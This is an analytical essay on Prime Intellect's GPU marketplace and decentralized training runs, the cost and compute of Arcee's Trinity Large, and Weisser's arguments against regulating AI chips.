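By July 2026, decentralized training was no longer a prominent part of Prime Intellect's offering. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) describes a company that trains open models and ships the same tools to its customers. The article lists compute, reinforcement learning, testing and deployment, but not decentralized training. This suggests that customers mostly pay for other things, though it doesn't rule out further runs across several sites.

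### Whose GPUs the runs used

| Run | Training | Machines | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion parameters, from scratch | Up to 112 H100s on three continents | 30 donors |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 32 billion, RL on QwQ-32B | One trusted cluster, plus outside workers with various GPUs | Volunteers for the outside workers; not stated for the cluster |
| INTELLECT-3, 2025 | 106 billion, worked examples and RL on GLM-4.5-Air | 512 H200s in one cluster | Not stated |

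None of these runs is an example of decentralized training on compute from the marketplace. In early 2025, Weisser described the contributors as friends and sponsors and said that all of them had so far donated their compute. The donors to INTELLECT-1 included the AI companies Hugging Face and Arcee AI, whose staff also helped write the technical report, and SemiAnalysis, which later reviewed Prime Intellect's clusters. Many other donors are listed only by online nicknames.

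INTELLECT-2 came after Weisser's remark and was open to anyone, but its supporters were much the same kind of people. Of the 18 names that Jaghouar and colleagues thank, eight had also contributed to INTELLECT-1, and two more appear to be the accounts of the report's own authors. The run used a test version of the protocol from the company's 2024 plan, with a shared ledger that recorded each worker's contribution, but the company had not yet built a market in which people sold their GPU time to a training run.

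The marketplace may have helped indirectly by attracting some sellers who later donated compute. Labenz described the company's compute partners as supplying both the marketplace and the training runs. Donated GPUs are free to the company, so they are worth using even if they spend a sixth of their time waiting. For a paying customer, scattered nodes make sense only if they are cheap enough to make up for the waiting.

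### Which machines to rent

If a model fits on one node, the location of the machines hardly matters. The INTELLECT-1 team could fit about 10 billion parameters on a node at the time, and newer GPUs with more memory can hold more. Scattered machines are also fine for many small experiments or for generating training data.

A team doing reinforcement learning on a larger model should rent one well-connected cluster for the trainer, and can add cheap machines elsewhere to generate the model's attempts at tasks. Spot machines suit this job because a worker can drop out without stopping the run. Weisser's idea of borrowing idle GPUs also makes the most sense here. The team would still have to set up the system and, if it accepts help from strangers, check their work.

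Pre-training a large model is the hardest case for scattered machines. At INTELLECT-1's 83 percent compute utilization, nodes on three continents would have to cost about 17 percent less than a cluster to make up for waiting time alone, while nodes within the United States would need a discount of only about 4 percent. Discounts that size are plausible, but these figures leave out any loss of quality and the engineers' time. Interruptions would reduce the savings from spot machines, even if their prices may look low enough to cover both. Under INTELLECT-1's rules, every node that returned after an interruption would pause all the others for 30 to 60 minutes, so a run with several interruptions a day would lose hours of work from every machine.

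## Judging whether the marketplace widens who can train large models

People who want to "democratize" AI may want at least four different things:

- cheaper GPU rental
- access to large clusters without long contracts
- the ability to train a model as good as the leading ones
- shared ownership of the models that result

Weisser has promised all of them at one time or another. Prime Intellect has made the most visible progress on access to clusters. Its effect on prices is hard to measure because its lowest advertised price was apparently a below-market offer on its own compute.

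The marketplace lets people rent GPUs in small numbers, which can be enough to adapt existing models. That was once the main business of Arcee AI, a San Francisco developer of open-weight models. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, said in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that 64 H100s had been "pretty sufficient" for the work. At October 2026 prices, they would cost about $126,000 a month, which many startups could afford. When Arcee decided to train a large model from scratch, it needed 32 times as many GPUs, and they were newer and much more expensive.

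### What Arcee got for $20 million

Arcee AI introduced Trinity Large on 27 January 2026. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens using a single cluster of 2,048 B300 GPUs. Pre-training took 33 days, or about 1.62 million GPU-hours (2,048 × 24 × 33). Arcee had about 30 employees, 13 of whom worked on its models every day.

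Arcee spent about $20 million on four models over six months, according to its own launch post, which Interconnects quotes. That sum covered compute, salaries, data, storage and operations. The models were Trinity Large and probably the two smaller Trinity models and a 4.5-billion-parameter model from the previous summer. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* mistakenly gives $20 million as the cost of Trinity Large's 33-day run, and The Decoder also attributes the full sum to that one model.

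Pre-training Trinity Large therefore cost less than $20 million. Even if it had used the whole budget, Arcee would have paid about $12.30 per GPU-hour, and the real price must have been well below that, since the smaller Trinity models alone took about 920,000 more GPU-hours on H200s. At the late November 2026 price of $10.85 per GPU-hour for a B300, Trinity Large's pre-training GPU-hours would cost $17.6 million, so Arcee might struggle to repeat the whole project on the same budget today.

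Few small companies could have taken this risk. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Arcee had $30 million in the bank when it started and spent 65 to 70 percent of its capital on the effort. "I bet the company on it," said its chief executive, Mark McQuade. The effort could easily have failed. Atkins recalled that early attempts seemed to go well until about a trillion tokens and then began to collapse, and the team spent the first ten days or so stabilizing the training.

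The hardware was also new, and Sirovatka and colleagues saw recurring GPU faults as a result, which updates gradually reduced. They kept spare nodes ready and set an alarm to go off if three minutes passed without a completed training step. The data center also took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. A customer who rents 2,048 GPUs needs both the money and staff who can handle these problems.

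### A private deal or a marketplace order

Sirovatka and colleagues describe the clusters as "managed by Prime Intellect", and Nvidia names Prime Intellect as Arcee's partner for compute. Neither gives the terms, but Arcee almost certainly negotiated a private deal rather than ordering through the website. Atkins said that it took "quite a while" to get the cluster and that Arcee planned its smaller models around the date it would become available. SemiAnalysis had also found that some large customers, which it didn't name, used clusters of about 1,000 GPUs outside the public marketplace.

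Arcee was not a typical customer, either. It had donated compute to INTELLECT-1, and its staff had helped write that model's technical report. Prime Intellect in turn helped with Trinity Large, and seven of the 23 people named as authors of that model's report work there, including Hagemann and the first two on the list. Another company, DatologyAI, prepared all the training text, including more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens that it generated. A team with no earlier ties to Prime Intellect would get GPUs and a support chat, but probably not this much help from its staff.

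Still, this is the best evidence that Prime Intellect has widened access to large clusters. Atkins said Arcee had never signed a big commitment for thousands of GPUs, and it doesn't seem to have needed a permanent cluster of that size. Trinity Large shows that a company of 30 people can get 2,048 of the newest GPUs for long enough to train a model, if it can wait and has the right connections. Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution in early 2025 that customers could now rent 1,000 H100s on demand, and that this had been impossible three to six months earlier. Trinity Large doesn't confirm that claim, because nobody has published how long Arcee had to commit for.

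The cluster also had to be in one place, because the team split each copy of the model across 128 GPUs, or 16 nodes, which had to exchange data constantly over a very fast network. So Arcee benefited from Prime Intellect's ability to find and run a cluster, not from the pooling of scattered machines that Weisser originally proposed.

### How far Trinity Large is from the leading models

Training Trinity Large took less computation than its 400 billion parameters suggest. The model is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model uses four of them, selected for each token, plus one that is always active. As a result, it uses only about 13 billion parameters per token. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the run needed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 13 billion parameters × 17 trillion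 tokens). Meta's Llama 3, which has almost the same number of parameters but uses all of them for every token, needed about 29 times as many.

For comparison with other models, the most useful estimates are in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

| Model | Operations used in training | Compared with Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | about 1/22 |
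| Trinity Large (2026) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| GPT-4 and others of its generation | roughly 2 × 10²⁵ | about 15 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | up to about 6 × 10²⁶ | up to about 450 times |

The last row is approximate. Epoch AI says that xAI's Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest models trained over the internet, which used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³. The figure in the table is based on the top of that range. At the bottom of the range, Grok 4 would have used about 45 times as much computation as Trinity Large.

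Epoch AI also estimates that one of the largest data centers of late 2025 could perform about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. At that speed, Trinity Large's pre-training, which took 33 days, would take about 75 minutes. The estimates are a year old, and the computation used to train leading models had been growing about fivefold a year, so the gap is probably wider now.

Arcee did well with the computing power it had. Before the model was finished, Atkins reported scores in the mid-80s on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and 75 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But he had aimed to match GLM-4.5, a Chinese model released the summer the project began, because he couldn't know what competitors would release six months later. In September 2026, McQuade was still trying to catch up with Chinese open-weight models, and he described American closed models as "far ahead"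 of the rest of the world's.

By then Arcee had raised more money, at least $150 million according to a source who spoke to Fortune. The small company had spent most of its savings on the first attempt, and the next will probably need backing from large investors. A marketplace can help a company like this find GPUs, but the company still has to raise the money to pay for them.

### Improving a model that someone else made

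Prime Intellect has more recently argued that outsiders can leave pre-training to others and use reinforcement learning to improve an existing model. Ramp's 35-billion-parameter model, Fast Ask, only finds answers in large files for Ramp's spreadsheet assistant. According to Prime Intellect, it beat Opus at this task and ran 27 percent faster than Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, at far lower cost.

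Ramp's small model could plausibly beat Opus at spreadsheet search. Finding something in a spreadsheet has a right answer, so a program can score thousands of attempts, and a company with real spreadsheets has good training material. A small model that does nothing else doesn't need most of Opus's knowledge. But the comparison comes from a funding announcement that gives no scores, and Ramp's co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, who praises the result in it, is also one of the investors. Beating Opus at spreadsheet search is also little evidence that Ramp could build a model like Opus.

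The argument also depends on someone else giving away a good model to start from. Prime Intellect doesn't name the model behind Fast Ask, but its own INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 started from models by the Chinese companies Alibaba and Z.ai. If those companies stopped publishing their models' parameters, everyone who relies on this method would be stuck with the last versions released.

Arcee spent its first years improving other people's models, then spent most of its capital to stop depending on them. Sirovatka and colleagues say this was partly because business customers often want to know where a model's training data came from, what its license allows and which country's laws apply to it. A company that only adapted the model may not be able to tell them.

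Atkins gave a more technical reason. He had noticed that some newer base models respond much better to reinforcement learning than older ones, because their developers add material in the last third or so of pre-training to prepare them for it. The developer of a base model therefore influences how much anyone else can improve it later. Reinforcement learning isn't always cheap, either. Arcee used about 1,000 B300 GPUs for this stage of Trinity Large's training.

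Prime Intellect is right that many more companies can now train a model that is useful to them, and 64 GPUs may be enough. But it overstates the case when it says that reinforcement learning changes who can build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Trinity Large may do more to spread that ability. Anyone can download it, including a version from partway through pre-training, before Arcee added any instruction-following examples, so a university that could never afford the original run can start from that version.

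### What became of shared ownership

An open license lets people use and modify Trinity Large, but doesn't give them a vote on what Arcee does next or a share of its revenue. Under the 2024 plan, contributors were to get something closer to ownership. Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution that Prime Intellect was legally an ordinary Delaware corporation, but that users would eventually "own a piece" of the system and earn money from it. Labenz noted at the time that the company had not yet carried out this part of its plan.

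That still seems to be true. Prime Intellect tested a ledger of contributions during INTELLECT-2, but it has neither announced a working system in which contributors own a model nor formally abandoned the idea. Its July 2026 list of next steps covers larger clusters, agents that work for days, automated AI research and models that keep learning while in use. Investors own shares in Prime Intellect and customers own the models they train, but the volunteers who lent it their GPUs seem to own neither.

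This is the clearest failure of the four, although it may not be permanent. Shared ownership would also be hard to reconcile with what the company now sells. Ramp wants a model that is trained on its own product and that its competitors don't have, so it wouldn't gain much by sharing it.

### Weisser's objection to regulating chips

If pooling GPUs really does spread the ability to train powerful models, it also makes that ability harder to control. Compute governance is the idea that governments can regulate AI by tracking or restricting access to the chips that train it. Weisser called this "extremely naive" and also "extremely dangerous". His reasons were roughly these:

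- Chips are already spread across America, Europe and Asia, in thousands of data centers and many private homes.
- If one country regulates them strictly, owners will move them to countries with laxer rules, as Bitcoin miners did when China banned mining.
- Responsible developers will obey the rules and malicious ones won't, so regulation weakens the wrong side.
- Decentralized training will let people build large models without a large data center for anyone to inspect.

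He also borrowed the physicist David Deutsch's comparison of regulating compute to regulating code or mathematics. This is the weakest part of the argument, because chips differ from code in ways that matter for regulation. In 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, a compute governance researcher, points out that anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip is a physical object that only one person can use at a time, and advanced chips come from very few suppliers. A government may also be able to find a building with 100,000 GPUs even if it can't find every copy of a program.

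Home GPUs are also less of an obstacle than Weisser suggests. Hagemann said in the same interview that the company's distributed training needed full nodes of high-end chips, mainly because of memory, and that home GPUs were more useful for generating training data. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* makes a similar point in defending a proposal to regulate AI chips. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules wouldn't affect an ordinary laptop, and hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one H100.

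Weisser's point about moving chips is stronger. Data centers go where power is cheap and rules are light, and he named Malaysia and Singapore as already booming. But a large AI cluster is harder to move than a Bitcoin mine because it needs a fast internal network and specialist staff. And if the country that controls the chip supply sets conditions on sales, those conditions can still apply abroad.

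### Whether decentralized training defeats the regulators

Weisser said that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had looked at Prime Intellect's work and said that advocates of compute governance needed to update their views. Labenz quoted Clark's newsletter, Import AI, in which Clark wrote that we might soon live in "a world of models trained continuously in the invisible global compute sea". That prediction doesn't amount to saying that governments shouldn't regulate chips.

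The largest training runs conducted over the internet are 1,000 times smaller than those of the leading models. Epoch AI found that these decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely because it would be hard to find enough people willing to contribute GPUs. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days, but not a current leading model.

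Regulators can enforce a rule aimed at the very largest models for several years by watching a few dozen sites. Hagemann objected that even the biggest companies will spread their training over several locations, but Epoch AI considers these easy to track too, because they are still large data centers joined by dedicated cables. A rule aimed at models like GPT-4 would be much harder to enforce, and harder every year. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, by a longtime skeptic of rules that apply above a set amount of computation, accepts them as a temporary way to get the largest developers talking to the government, but not as a basis for anything that imposes real costs.

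A marketplace that supplies GPUs to underfunded scientists will also attract some people who want to do harm, and both can use a model that anyone can download. Weisser answered that most people use powerful technology lawfully, as they do cars and the internet, and that governments should concentrate on the few who don't. He thought openness made AI safer because outsiders could examine a model, find weaknesses in its safeguards and help fix them. He wouldn't want to hand healthcare or education to a system that nobody outside the company that made it could inspect. He also wanted defensive technology to advance faster than offensive technology.

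Openness probably helps people find flaws sooner. But those flaws are hard to fix, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and someone who wants the unsafe version can keep it.

### What a broker can check

A marketplace may make oversight easier. Without one, a customer can rent from 50 clouds separately, and no single company sees the whole order. A broker handles the account, the payment and the request for machines, so it is well placed to notice when an unknown customer wants 1,000 GPUs. Private deals are even easier to check because both sides negotiate them in person. Small rentals are harder to check because investigating everyone who wants eight GPUs for an afternoon would remove the convenience that makes a broker useful.

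The United States has given providers a reason to care about this. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Earlier controls focused on where the chips went, so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. This partly supports Weisser, since demand did move to other countries. But the government then extended its rules to the data centers there, which he had implied it couldn't do effectively.

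As described, the requirement applies to the chips and the data centers, so a broker that owns neither probably doesn't need a license to arrange a rental. But a data center can't tell how much computing power it supplies to Chinese companies when customers rent through a broker, so it will probably ask the broker who they are. It is less clear whether Prime Intellect would need a license for a large cluster that it leases in its own name and rents out again.
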